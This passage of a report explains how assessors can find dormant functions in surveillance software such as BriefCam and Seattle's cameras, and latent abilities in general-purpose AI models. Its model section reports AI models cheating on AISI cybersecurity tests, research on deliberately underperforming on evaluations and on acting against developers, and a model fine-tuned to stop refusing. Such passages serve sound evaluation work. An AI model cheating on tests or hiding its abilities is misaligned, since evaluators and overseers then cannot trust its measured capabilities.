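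The provider's documents then give a list of functions that might be present. The assessor can compare that list with the installed system to see which functions are there and which are switched on. Finally, the assessor can examine the equipment and connections around the software and look for traces of past use.

| Source | What an assessor can learn from it | What the assessor may miss |
|---|---|---|
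| Release notes | Which version added a function, and when | Changes the provider left out, and whether this copy has that version |
| Administrator manual | How to turn a function on or off, and what the log keeps | The function's present state |
| Licence tiers and price lists | What the deployer could buy, and for how much | Whether the code is already installed |
| Default settings | Which functions are on unless someone acts | Changes made locally |
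| Running services | What is working today | What ran last month, and services that start only on demand |
| Interfaces to other software | Where footage and results can go | What the other software does with them |
| Sensors and hardware | Physical limits, and unused parts such as microphones | Processing on another computer |
| Data connections | Which watchlists and databases the system can consult | Files that staff copy by hand, and legal powers to demand data |
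| Contract terms on updates | Who may add functions, and with how much notice | What the provider will add |

The manual and the screen are most useful together, because the manual describes the product as the provider sells it and the screen shows how somebody has set it up. A menu that appears in the manual but not on the screen probably belongs to a switched-off function. Release notes are worth reading from the version the deployer bought up to the newest one available, because the deployer can usually get the newest version even if it hasn't installed it.

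The assessor should ask the supplier for the full price list, including modules the deployer did not buy, and ask in writing whether the code for those modules is already on the server. Asking about each function by what it does is safer than asking by name. In the Roubaix case, the supplier's letter dealt only with face detection. A question about "any way to pick out one person" would have been harder to answer so narrowly.

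Missing hardware can keep a software function from running, but often only until someone buys the part, such as the graphics card that some French installations of BriefCam lacked. Unused sensors, such as the microphones in San Diego's streetlights, suggest what a later version of the software might do.

Assessors should list exports separately, because staff may be able to run another company's software on downloaded footage, as in the Flock example.

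The assessor also has to find out how many people hold an administrator account. A manual may say that only an administrator can turn on a function, but this restricts little if most users are administrators. Duthe and colleagues note that this was the case with BriefCam in the French police.

### The examination at Cœur Côte Fleurie

A court ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes in Normandy, to erase personal data from BriefCam. The group then hired the consultancy CNPP to find out whether the group had used facial recognition. CNPP's examiner worked on site on 6 and 7 December 2023, and a *commissaire de justice*, a French public officer who can certify evidence, attended parts of the work. There were two servers, one running the BriefCam software and the other holding its database.

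The examiner began with the product's history. The group said it had bought version 4.3 in August 2016, and the server now ran version 6.2. According to the provider's release notes, facial recognition was added in version 5.2, in April 2018, so the group had received it in an update. The provider supplied the function switched on, so the administrator's guide explained how to turn it off.

Next, the examiner compared the screens with the user manual. The manual showed a facial recognition menu in the search module and another for face watchlists, but the group's copy had neither.

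Software can hide a menu while the program behind it keeps running, so a missing menu does not prove that a function is off. The examiner therefore opened the administration pages and found that the three services that run facial recognition had stopped. Three related settings also differed from their default values. Together, these findings are strong evidence that facial recognition was off that day.

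To look for past use, the examiner worked out what a user would have to do to search for a face. In this version, the user had to create a watchlist and give the software an image, and the audit log recorded each new watchlist. The log contained one face watchlist, which an IT department account had created at 16:20 on 28 February 2023 and deleted 7.9 seconds later, according to the database behind the log.

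The examiner then checked what data the software still held. A database table for face watchlists contained four entries, all with the code for lists that the software creates automatically. BriefCam's provider explained that the software creates an empty list for each new case and gives it a different code from a list that a user makes. The four entries were therefore not evidence of searches. The folder where the software would keep images of wanted faces was empty.

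CNPP counted the February watchlist as one use but concluded that the group had not "actively" used facial recognition in the previous 365 days. Eight seconds is very short for an investigation, and someone in the IT department may have been trying out the menu. But the entry shows that staff could reach the function at the time.

### How much the examination proved

The evidence about December 2023 is much better than the evidence about earlier years, because the log went back only 365 days. If the group had installed version 5.2 as soon as it came out, it would have had facial recognition for about 68 months by the time of the examination, and the log would have covered 12 of them.

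CNPP also could not tell when someone had turned the function off. The "Last Update" column in the administration pages showed only when the display had refreshed. Somebody created a face watchlist in February, so the function was presumably still on then. Someone may have disabled it at any time in the next nine months, including the three weeks after Disclose published its article.

The empty image folder is weak evidence of what it held earlier, because anyone could have deleted its contents. Two weeks before the examination, the court had also ordered the group to erase personal data. CNPP does not say whether staff had erased anything from that folder.

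Someone could have altered the log. BriefCam's administration pages offered no way to edit or delete entries, but two accounts could write directly to the database that stored them. Another log on the server contained the passwords for the accounts that gave access to the database. CNPP reports no sign of tampering but describes no test for it. An examiner could look for missing entries by comparing the database with an older backup. A deployer could send a copy of each entry to a computer outside the administrator's control.

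BriefCam was not fully working either. It would not import video, probably because the servers had been abruptly shut down and restarted, and the provider's support staff failed to repair it in an afternoon. The examiner therefore could not run a search to confirm that facial recognition was unavailable, or turn the function on to see how easily it worked. A later examiner could avoid this by copying the disks before anyone shuts down or changes the system.

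The group of communes commissioned the work while it was challenging the court order, and CNPP describes the report's contents as evidence that the group had not used the function. That is a reason for caution, although CNPP did disclose the February watchlist, which did not help its client.

The group asked about only one function, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory. BriefCam also has a module called RESPOND, which sends live alerts when something in the footage matches a chosen combination of filters. CNPP states that the group does not use RESPOND but describes no check of it. Live alerts could matter as much to residents as face searches, so an assessor would need to examine that module's settings and log entries too.

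The examination also casts doubt on what the national inspectors, Duthe and colleagues, said about BriefCam's logs, which was that they did not show which functions officers had activated. At Cœur Côte Fleurie, the log recorded a face watchlist, the account that created it and the time. Older versions may have recorded less. The inspectors may also have meant that the log recorded individual actions, so a reader would have to infer the function.

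If any of the ministry's copies kept the same kind of log, an examiner could have searched that log for face watchlists from the riots of summer 2023. Those entries would have been less than a year old when the inspectors reported in February 2024. An assessor who hears that a system keeps no useful record should ask to see the log and work out which entries the function would leave.

CNPP and the inspectors also disagree about when the function appeared. The release notes CNPP consulted place it in version 5.2, from April 2018, while the inspectors place it in version 5.3, from November. The gendarmerie equipped 36 investigation units between January and September 2018. If the earlier date is right, some of those copies may have included facial recognition from the start, and the inspectors' count of 29 licences with the function could be too low. An assessor should save the release notes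 for each version, because an error of one version can change which copies need checking.

### A register of dormant functions

Assessors can record the results of such an examination in a short register with one row for each function. The entries below are for the council's traffic cameras, which are a fictional example.

| Function | Present state | Activation step | Who can take it | Record it leaves | Likely harm |
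|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces against a watchlist | Installed on all 40 cameras; no licence; no watchlist | Buy a licence key, then load photographs from the police | An official who can approve €8,000, with the supplier and the police | An invoice, a data-sharing agreement and a log entry for each watchlist, kept for one year | Police stop the wrong person, or residents avoid demonstrations because the cameras could identify them |
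| Flagging "aggressive behaviour" | Installed; hidden in this version; in the standard menu of the next one | Install the update, then tick a box | The supplier, then any of three administrators | A new version number and one line in the log, which does not name the administrator | Police respond to people who are only arguing or playing, and staff watch some groups more closely than others |

The register should begin with the software version, the date of the check and the name of the person who did it. Each entry should include evidence, such as a photograph of the settings page. If the assessor could not check a function, its entry should read "unknown", because readers will take "off" to mean that someone checked.

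The column on present state often needs more detail than "on" or "off". Preston council, for example, could truthfully say that it uses facial recognition on 130 cameras or on one, depending on whether cameras without a watchlist count. Assessors can remove the ambiguity by recording separately whether a function is installed, licensed, enabled and connected to data. Such records might also have prevented three other councils from giving conflicting answers about their cameras.

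The column on records should include how long each record lasts. An assessor can test this by turning the function on in a spare copy of the system and looking for the entry. Some records may exist outside the software. In a few French police services that used BriefCam often, for example, administrators kept their own lists of uses, but they started late and the lists are incomplete.

The assessor should describe the likely harm specifically enough for a councillor to picture it, such as "wrongful accusation" rather than "privacy risk", which could apply to every row. In August 2026, a Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused its use of facial recognition after someone wrongly accused a man of shoplifting there, Liberty Investigates reports. The earlier comparison of likelihood, harm and cost can then help decide which rows need a full assessment.

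CNPP's examination gives a rough idea of the time needed. It took about a day and a half on site, including the failed repair and the search for past use of one function. A council only listing what its cameras could do can skip most of the search for past use, although it would have more functions to cover. The provider could do much of the work once for all its customers by supplying a register with the first, third and fifth columns filled in. Each deployer would then add the state of its own copy, who can change it and what harm that could do locally.

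Keeping the register up to date takes less work than starting it. After an update, staff can add or change rows by checking the new release notes and the saved photographs. They also need to do this when somebody connects a new database or gives another organisation access, because the version number may stay the same.

### What formal guidance asks for

The main international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It offers guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and covers how a system and its "foreseeable applications" affect people. The law firm CMS explains in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that organisations do not need certification.

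An assessor can record a switched-off function under several of the standard's headings, which separately cover a system's functionalities and capabilities, its intended uses, its unintended uses and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. None of these headings is specifically for unused functions, so an organisation could fill in every part with only the functions it plans to use.

ISO/IEC's definition of an intended use as one "for which an AI system is designed" could add to the confusion. The supplier designed the council's cameras to match faces, so face matching is an intended use even though the council approved the cameras only for counting traffic. A council officer who looked for dormant functions under "unintended uses" would miss it. A deployer that follows the standard should therefore keep separate lists of what the provider designed the product to do and what the deployer has approved.

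The scope an organisation chooses also affects which functions are listed. In the final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC allowed an assessment to cover the whole system or only a component with functions that users can explicitly use. An assessment of only such a component might leave out a function that only an administrator can see, which an assessment of the whole system should include.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addresses changes of use more directly. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under this method, an organisation should consider how people might misuse a system, including by using it beyond its intended purpose, before deciding whether to build or deploy it.

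A later question in HUDERIA covers the potential to repurpose a system in ways that raise new ethical or legal concerns. The explanation mentions scope creep and attributes much of this potential to design choices, such as modular software, open interfaces and models that people can transfer to other tasks. Its example is a face verification system that someone later uses to identify petty criminals at a concert. After such a change, the organisation should update or repeat the assessment.

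HUDERIA therefore covers unused functions whenever somebody could repurpose the system through them, which makes it the closest of these documents to an assessment of reachable capability. Its question about repurposing does not tell an assessor how to find those functions, so it works best with a register. The assessor should list the functions before deciding whether the system poses so little risk that the organisation can skip HUDERIA's later stages. Otherwise, a traffic counter could easily qualify because the assessor has not yet noticed its face matcher.

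US guidance on medical devices is narrower. A health app may include a function that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews, such as analysing a heart rhythm, and others that it does not, such as a fitness diary. Under its 2020 guidance on products with multiple functions, the FDA does not generally review the other functions themselves, but may assess how they affect the safety and effectiveness of the one it does review.

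By the same test, an assessor of the council's cameras would ask whether an idle face matcher could slow down the traffic counter or make it less secure, but would not have to ask what might happen to residents if someone turned the face matcher on. The FDA's approach covers an unused function only through its effect on an approved one, so it would be a useful extra check for the cameras but a poor substitute for the register.

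Guidance could also help with inconsistent naming. One supplier may call a function "similar appearance search" and another "person re-identification", so an assessor comparing two products could miss that both follow people between cameras. The draft ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* proposes common terms for describing what AI systems can do. If suppliers adopted them, assessors could compare registers across products and more easily notice when an update brings back a function under a different name.

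## How assessors can look for latent abilities in a general-purpose model

Most abilities of a general-purpose model form during training and are not programmed one at a time, so they don't come with a name, a menu and a manual as a camera system's face matcher does. Even developers discover much of what a new model can do by testing it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game".

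A model's test results depend partly on the prompt, the tools, the computing time and any further training. An assessor therefore has to decide which abilities to look for and how hard to look, and then judge what any failure means.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

By Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model is capable of a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and a method of choosing the next word, under which its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as aiming at the task. The word "tried" in the earlier short version does not imply that the model has intentions.

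An assessor can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when the assessor replaces 23 with 24, but not when the assessor rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to reply 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails the check. Similar checks can expose a model that has memorised a test's answers.

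Testing gives only a lower bound on ability, because a model has an ability if it reliably does the task under "some set of background conditions." An assessor can show that a model has the ability by finding one such set, but nobody can rule out every possible prompt and tool to show that it lacks the ability.

Refusals also make latent abilities harder to assess, because they mostly affect how often a model attempts a task, not how well it performs when it does. If a model refuses to guess a resident's religion, the assessor learns nothing about how accurate its guesses would be.

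The definition is harder to apply to a task that a model can do only after brief further training. Suppose a model does no better than chance at telling whether the same person wrote two complaints. A contractor spends an afternoon training it on 500 pairs, and it then answers correctly nine times in ten. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its structure and weights, so by their definition the training has produced a new model. The original had the ability only if some prompt or other condition would have brought it out.

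They accept brief training as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, because an afternoon of training is so little compared with what came before. The evidence is stronger if the original model was not attempting the task, for instance if it commented on the tone of the letters instead of comparing them. In that case, the training may only have directed it to the task. If it was already comparing the letters but making mistakes, the 500 pairs may have taught it something new.

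A risk assessor can leave that question open. The council could pay for the same afternoon's work, so the ability is reachable either way.

Assessors also need to define "reliably" with a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if its chance of success exceeds a chosen threshold within a limit on computation. The right threshold depends on the harm. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts is useless for sorting complaints, but someone who needs only one success and can make 50 independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

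### Deciding what to look for

Evaluators usually begin with *threat modelling*, which means working out who might use a system to harm whom, and how. They then design *proxy tasks*, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful act, such as breaking into a simulated network.

If threat modelling identifies a plausible route to harm, the assessor has a reason to test the model, but not evidence that it has the ability. Finding no route shows only that the people involved did not think of one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warn that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Threat modelling is easier for a council's software, because the likely users are council staff and an assessor can ask them what they have wished the software could do.

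### Structured test sets

A *test set* is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model gets 60 out of 100 cybersecurity questions right, an assessor can expect it to get roughly 50 to 70 per cent of similar questions right. Real tasks may differ from the test questions, so the score is much weaker evidence about what the model would do in an actual attack.

A good score shows that the model can do tasks like those in the test under the same conditions, provided it did not memorise the answers or break the rules. Models break the rules often enough to matter. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, five recent models cheated in about 8 to 14 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

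A poor score shows only that the model failed under the conditions tested. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw in an early test. When other researchers ran the same model inside better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times.

### Better prompts, more tools and more time

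The supporting software in that example is a form of elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much such techniques improve a model's performance. It reviews published results for tool use, prompting, software that organises a model's work into steps, methods for choosing among several answers, and further training on better data.

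The published tests used different scales, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*:

G = C′ / C

The gain is C′ divided by C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is the computation that would have been needed to reach the improved score by training alone. For example, after the small model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent as much computation as its original training.

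Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and the further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single figure. Many gains were also confined to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 does not mean that a model became as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the computation. The figures are for models from 2023 and earlier, but they show that a deployer could sometimes cheaply obtain an ability that the original tests missed.

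*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate of how models perform when they can work for longer. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 100 tasks from each of five test sets. The token limit per attempt was between 5 and 30 million, depending on the test, and models could keep submitting new answers. In half of the attempts, the model saw the score for each answer. The table compares results at the usual published limit with results at this higher one.

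| Test set | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
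| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software work look small partly because evaluators already use high token limits for it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software tests when the limit rose from 1 to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved even from a very low starting point. AISI thinks extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

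Results on the first two tests varied widely around their averages, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. This matters more for harms where the user can't tell which answer is right. A burglar trying door codes learns at once which one works, but an official with ten guesses from a model about a resident's health has no such check.

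A low token limit can hide an ability completely. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from higher limits. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, had an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task that takes a human about 40 minutes. Given 50 million tokens, it had the same chance of completing a task that takes a human about four hours.

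The way the supporting software organises the work also matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three set-ups on questions that require web searches and reading files. In the first, a single model alternated between thinking and acting. In the second, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all using the same model.

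Changing the set-up moved one model's score on the harder questions by 28 percentage points, excluding runs affected by a software fault. When Starace included those runs and counted the failed ones as wrong, the difference was 14 points, and for the other four models it ranged from 6 to 20. The simplest set-up also had different web tools, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, an assessor who had tried only one set-up could have seriously underestimated some of the models.

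When elicitation succeeds, anyone with the same model, tools and budget could probably get the same result. When it fails but the score was still rising as the test stopped, more time would probably have revealed more ability. A flat score shows only that more time had stopped helping in that set-up.

### Testing after further training

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of a model with downloadable weights should test a reasonable range of ways someone might feasibly modify it, including by further training.

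*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for latent abilities in gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to the web, or in cybersecurity, with access to a practice computer. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

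The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it would not answer, while the trained version did better than human experts. An assessor who had tested only the ordinary version and ignored the reason for the zero would have missed the ability. In other areas the model really was weak. For example, it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that task.

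Removing refusals hardly changed the cybersecurity scores, because the original model had not refused those tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. In the simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points.

OpenAI says its internal safety group concluded that the trained model had not reached the company's "High" level of risk in either field. However, OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have found the model's maximum ability, because their training datasets were fairly small and their tools basic. The result is also weak evidence about later models. By spring 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish.

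If a model shows an ability after further training, someone with similar data, skill and money could obtain that ability too, though the released version may not have it. A negative result shows that this particular training did not produce the ability. When the weights are public, the negative result also has to hold against future techniques, because the developer can't recall the copies.

A negative result from a million-dollar effort would greatly reassure a council, since no contractor it hired would do nearly as much. But OpenAI's study tested for help with biological threats and hacking, and did not cover inferring private facts from letters, which a council would also want to know about.

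### Automated discovery

The methods so far require someone to think of an ability before testing for it. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model to propose tasks for another. The first model is given a sample of earlier tasks, generates a new one and writes code to score it. It then discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. The second model attempts each remaining task several times, and the software records consistent successes and failures.

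OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks included programming, legal interpretation and puzzles. The model solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Human reviewers considered 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, but it was slightly too lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks. A reported success is therefore preliminary evidence that an assessor needs to check by hand.

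This kind of search cannot show that it has found every ability. After 5,000 rounds, about one proposal in five was still new. The results also depended on which model proposed the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for the same GPT-4o, including more unusual ones. Using several proposing models would widen the search. The experiment covered only text tasks with a single reply, so it would have missed abilities that need images, tools or a long conversation.

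### When a negative result is reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. The proxy tasks must be good substitutes, so that a model that fails them could not do the real task by another route. And the elicitation must have been good enough to bring out the ability if the model had it.

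The last assumption has a large effect on how much an assessor can learn. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can do some harmful task, and that the test would reveal the ability 60 per cent of the time if the model had it. After a negative result, the chance is:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

The assessor has only halved the original estimate. If the test would reveal the ability 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. (These figures are invented, and assume that the test never shows an ability the model lacks.)

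How good the elicitation has to be depends on the danger. For misuse by people, evaluators need to be better than the likely misusers at bringing out the model's abilities, but they don't need to find its limit. They can gain an advantage over ordinary users, who have only monitored access, by testing a version that does not refuse or by training the model further. This advantage largely disappears if anyone can download the weights.

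By this standard, assessing a council's software is fairly easy. It is very hard to get more out of a model than a hostile government's hackers could, but an assessor with a week can probably get more out of it than an officer who tries a few prompts between meetings. If the assessor doesn't find an ability, that can be good evidence that staff won't manage to use it in the current version, even though the model may still have it.

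Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions are much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a system might use abilities that no evaluator had found, or deliberately do badly on a test. Further training can counter deliberate failure when evaluators have good examples to train on, but not when the ability exceeds what people can demonstrate.

Evaluators have made some progress since those papers appeared in late 2024. At the time, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no principled method could show whether evaluators had brought out all of a model's abilities. AISI now tests models at several computing budgets and is working on "minimum informative budgets", based on whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget rises. It has also published guidance on running such tests, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.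 These efforts make weak elicitation easier to recognise, but a score that stops rising with the budget can still reflect a poor set-up.

Barnett and Thiergart also thought that later models might depend less on supporting software, though they called this very uncertain. The evidence since then is mixed. In Starace's full results, GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the harder questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 varied more than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. AISI found in March 2026 that newer models gained more from larger budgets than older models did. So an assessor can't assume that a stronger model will show its full ability in a simple test.

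### Who can test what

A provider can run almost any technical test on its own model. The council usually accesses the model through a product that the provider controls, and an outside assessor may have only an ordinary account.

| Test | Who can run it | What the council needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools in the product | The council, or an outsider with an account | The exact model version, and notice before it changes |
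| Long runs | Anyone who can pay | Scores at several budgets, and whether they were still rising |
| A version that does not refuse | The provider, anyone to whom it gives access, or others if the weights are public | Whether it tested such a version, and the results |
| Further training | The provider, or others if the service allows it or the weights are public | The amount of data, the cost, and scores before and after |
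| Use on local records by local staff | The council | Which databases and tools the product can connect to |

The provider should also say which abilities it did not test for. Otherwise, a council that wants to know about profiling could take false reassurance from a long report on biological weapons. For each test, an assessor needs to know how many attempts the model had, what counted as success and whether anyone told it when it was right. McFadyen and colleagues show how much such details can change a score.

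Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold anything that would alert attackers to new methods. They also propose halting development if the justifications are inadequate, which makes sense only for the catastrophic risks they have in mind. A council could take the milder step of assuming that the model has any ability the provider has not adequately tested for.

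Councils that use the most advanced models do not receive the full reports that EU rules require on those models, and published research is only a partial substitute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, describes a "publication elicitation gap", in which published studies may reflect less than a model can do. The gap may depend on publication delays, researchers' access to models and how they report their methods. Before relying on such a study, an assessor should check which model the researchers tested and with what tools.

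### Could a complaints sorter profile residents?

Suppose a council uses a general-purpose model to send complaints to the right department. Its data protection officer asks whether the model could also profile the people who write them. (The case and its figures are invented.)

"Profile" is too vague to test, so the assessor asks staff what they might want to know about residents. A manager would like to find people who complain under several names. A housing officer wonders whether the letters show who is ill and might need help. The assessor also has another model propose 300 questions that an official might ask. Most are useless, but one is about who is likely to sue, which nobody had mentioned.

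Testing these abilities on real letters would itself mean profiling residents, so the assessor pays 60 volunteers to write complaints about imaginary problems and answer some questions about themselves.

For the manager's question, the assessor makes 200 pairs of letters. In half the pairs, the same person wrote both letters. When asked a plain question, the model is right 54 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. With a few worked examples and more time to compare the letters, it is right 81 per cent of the time. The assessor changes names and topics to check that the model is responding to the writing, and the result holds. The model therefore has the ability, and any member of staff could use it by writing a better prompt.

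It might still work poorly on the council's archive. If the model is wrong about 19 per cent of pairs by different people, comparing one letter with 10,000 letters by others would produce about 1,900 false matches. The manager might accuse hundreds of residents of using false names.

The assessor finds no sign that the model can answer the housing officer's question. Half of the letter writers have a long-term illness, and the model is right about who does 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Better prompts don't help. But it gives a definite answer for 190 of the 200 letters instead of saying that it can't tell, so an official could still use it to produce a worthless list of "probably ill" residents. For this kind of harm, the assessor has to test both whether the model will produce a profile and whether the profile is accurate.

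The assessor then asks the provider whether customers can train the model further, and whether the provider has tested the model's ability to infer health from text. The provider says customers can train the model, but it has not tested that ability. The council's register should therefore record that the model can match letters by the same writer, and that it will label people as ill even though it cannot tell whether they are. The register should list as "unknown" whether further training would make those labels accurate. Each entry should also give the prompts and tools the assessor used.

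## Whether switching on a function leads to a new assessment in practice

Even a complete register of dormant functions doesn't ensure that anyone will assess a function before staff use it. In the earlier example, the council could leave face matching out of its first assessment only if a new assessment would come before activation at least nine times in ten. Someone would have to notice the change, decide that it matters, and finish the assessment in time. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds in only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent of cases. To reach 90 per cent, each step would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.)

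Seattle is a useful test because it has had a reassessment trigger since 2017 and publishes many of the decisions it makes under it.

### The words that decide what counts as a change

Seattle's first surveillance law, from 2013, covered only equipment. In 2016, residents learned that the police had acquired software for monitoring social media, and the council replaced the law with Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017). The new law requires a department to hold at least one community meeting before it acquires a surveillance technology, in addition to the impact report and council vote described earlier.

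Seattle requires a department's impact report to describe "reasonably foreseeable surveillance capabilities" outside the department's proposed use. Departments must therefore disclose some dormant capabilities, though the law doesn't expressly require them to assess what would happen if someone activated those capabilities. The council last amended the law in 2018, according to the Seattle Office of City Auditor (2024). Madison Park Times' *Seattle Council updating legislation regulating surveillance technology* reported that the draft amendment kept the disclosure requirement. Departments don't always comply. The police department's impact report omitted the recording function on the SWAT team's pole cameras, described earlier.

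The 2017 text treats later changes in four ways. The last column applies them to the fictional council's traffic cameras.

| Change | What the law requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change in "the purpose or manner in which a surveillance technology may be used" | A council vote | Police start searching the footage |
| "Any material change in surveillance capabilities, such as through technology upgrades" | An updated impact report | A new version starts recording sound |
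| Routine updates that "do not materially upgrade surveillance capabilities" | Nothing | A correction to the vehicle counter |
| An urgent security patch that also changes capabilities | The department may install it, but must normally wait for approval before using the new capability | A security fix arrives with face matching |

It is unclear which row covers switching on a function that was present from the start. The law defines a surveillance capability as the ability to "collect, capture, transmit, or record data" that someone could use for surveillance. Face matching analyses footage the cameras already record, so on a literal reading it adds no such capability. The first row would still apply, because matching faces changes the manner of use. For many switched-off functions, the words about use therefore matter more than the words about capability.

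The city's own policy is broader. Its definition of material changes includes "new capabilities and uses" that are not in the approved impact report. But a department that follows the law will already have listed face matching in its report, as a capability outside the proposed use. An official could argue that switching it on is therefore not a material change, which would defeat the purpose of listing it. A department can prevent this argument by stating beside each listed capability that the council has not approved its use.

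Under Seattle's rule on security patches, the French police could have installed the BriefCam update that added facial recognition, but they could not have used the function. Seattle's chief technology officer can make an exception if using the new capability is unavoidable. The department must then seek approval as soon as possible and tell the council how it has used the capability since the upgrade. These rules work only if someone at the city finds out what the patch contains.

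### From 60 police cameras to hundreds of traffic cameras

On 8 October 2024, Seattle City Council approved police cameras and the software for the Real Time Crime Center. The council's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation* describes a pilot in places where gun violence, human trafficking and persistent felony crime were concentrated. Academics would evaluate the pilot, with assessments at the end of 2025 and 2026. The council, which expected the system might grow but wanted evidence first, also asked the police to study whether cameras could work in other neighbourhoods and against other problems, such as illegal street racing.

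The city's Community Surveillance Working Group, an advisory body, had to review the proposal. Barnett reports that in July 2024 it urged the mayor and council not to install the cameras because of concerns about privacy and freedom of expression. The council still approved the cameras.

The crime centre opened on 20 May 2025. About three weeks later, the police proposed changes to both impact reports and wanted to stop calling the programme a pilot, according to Sundberg's *SPD wants to stop calling its surveillance program a "pilot"*. They wanted cameras in three more neighbourhoods and access to hundreds of the transport department's traffic cameras. The council agreed on 9 September, with two members voting against. The Urbanist pointed out that the planned evaluation had not begun.

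The traffic cameras are a real version of the fictional council's system. According to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Usage Review*, engineers watched them to detect and respond to traffic problems, and residents could see the live pictures on a public website. The city also used the cameras in emergencies and during major events. The police could use this network without new cameras or a new function once they had permission and a connection to their own software.

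Seattle's trigger applied to this change, so the police had to ask for a public vote. Two city bodies, the Community Police Commission and the Office for Civil Rights, raised concerns about the expansion, and the police chief responded two days before the vote. The council also added an amendment aimed at avoiding cooperation with federal civil immigration enforcement, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). A rule that applied only to new purchases might not have covered the connection to the traffic cameras.

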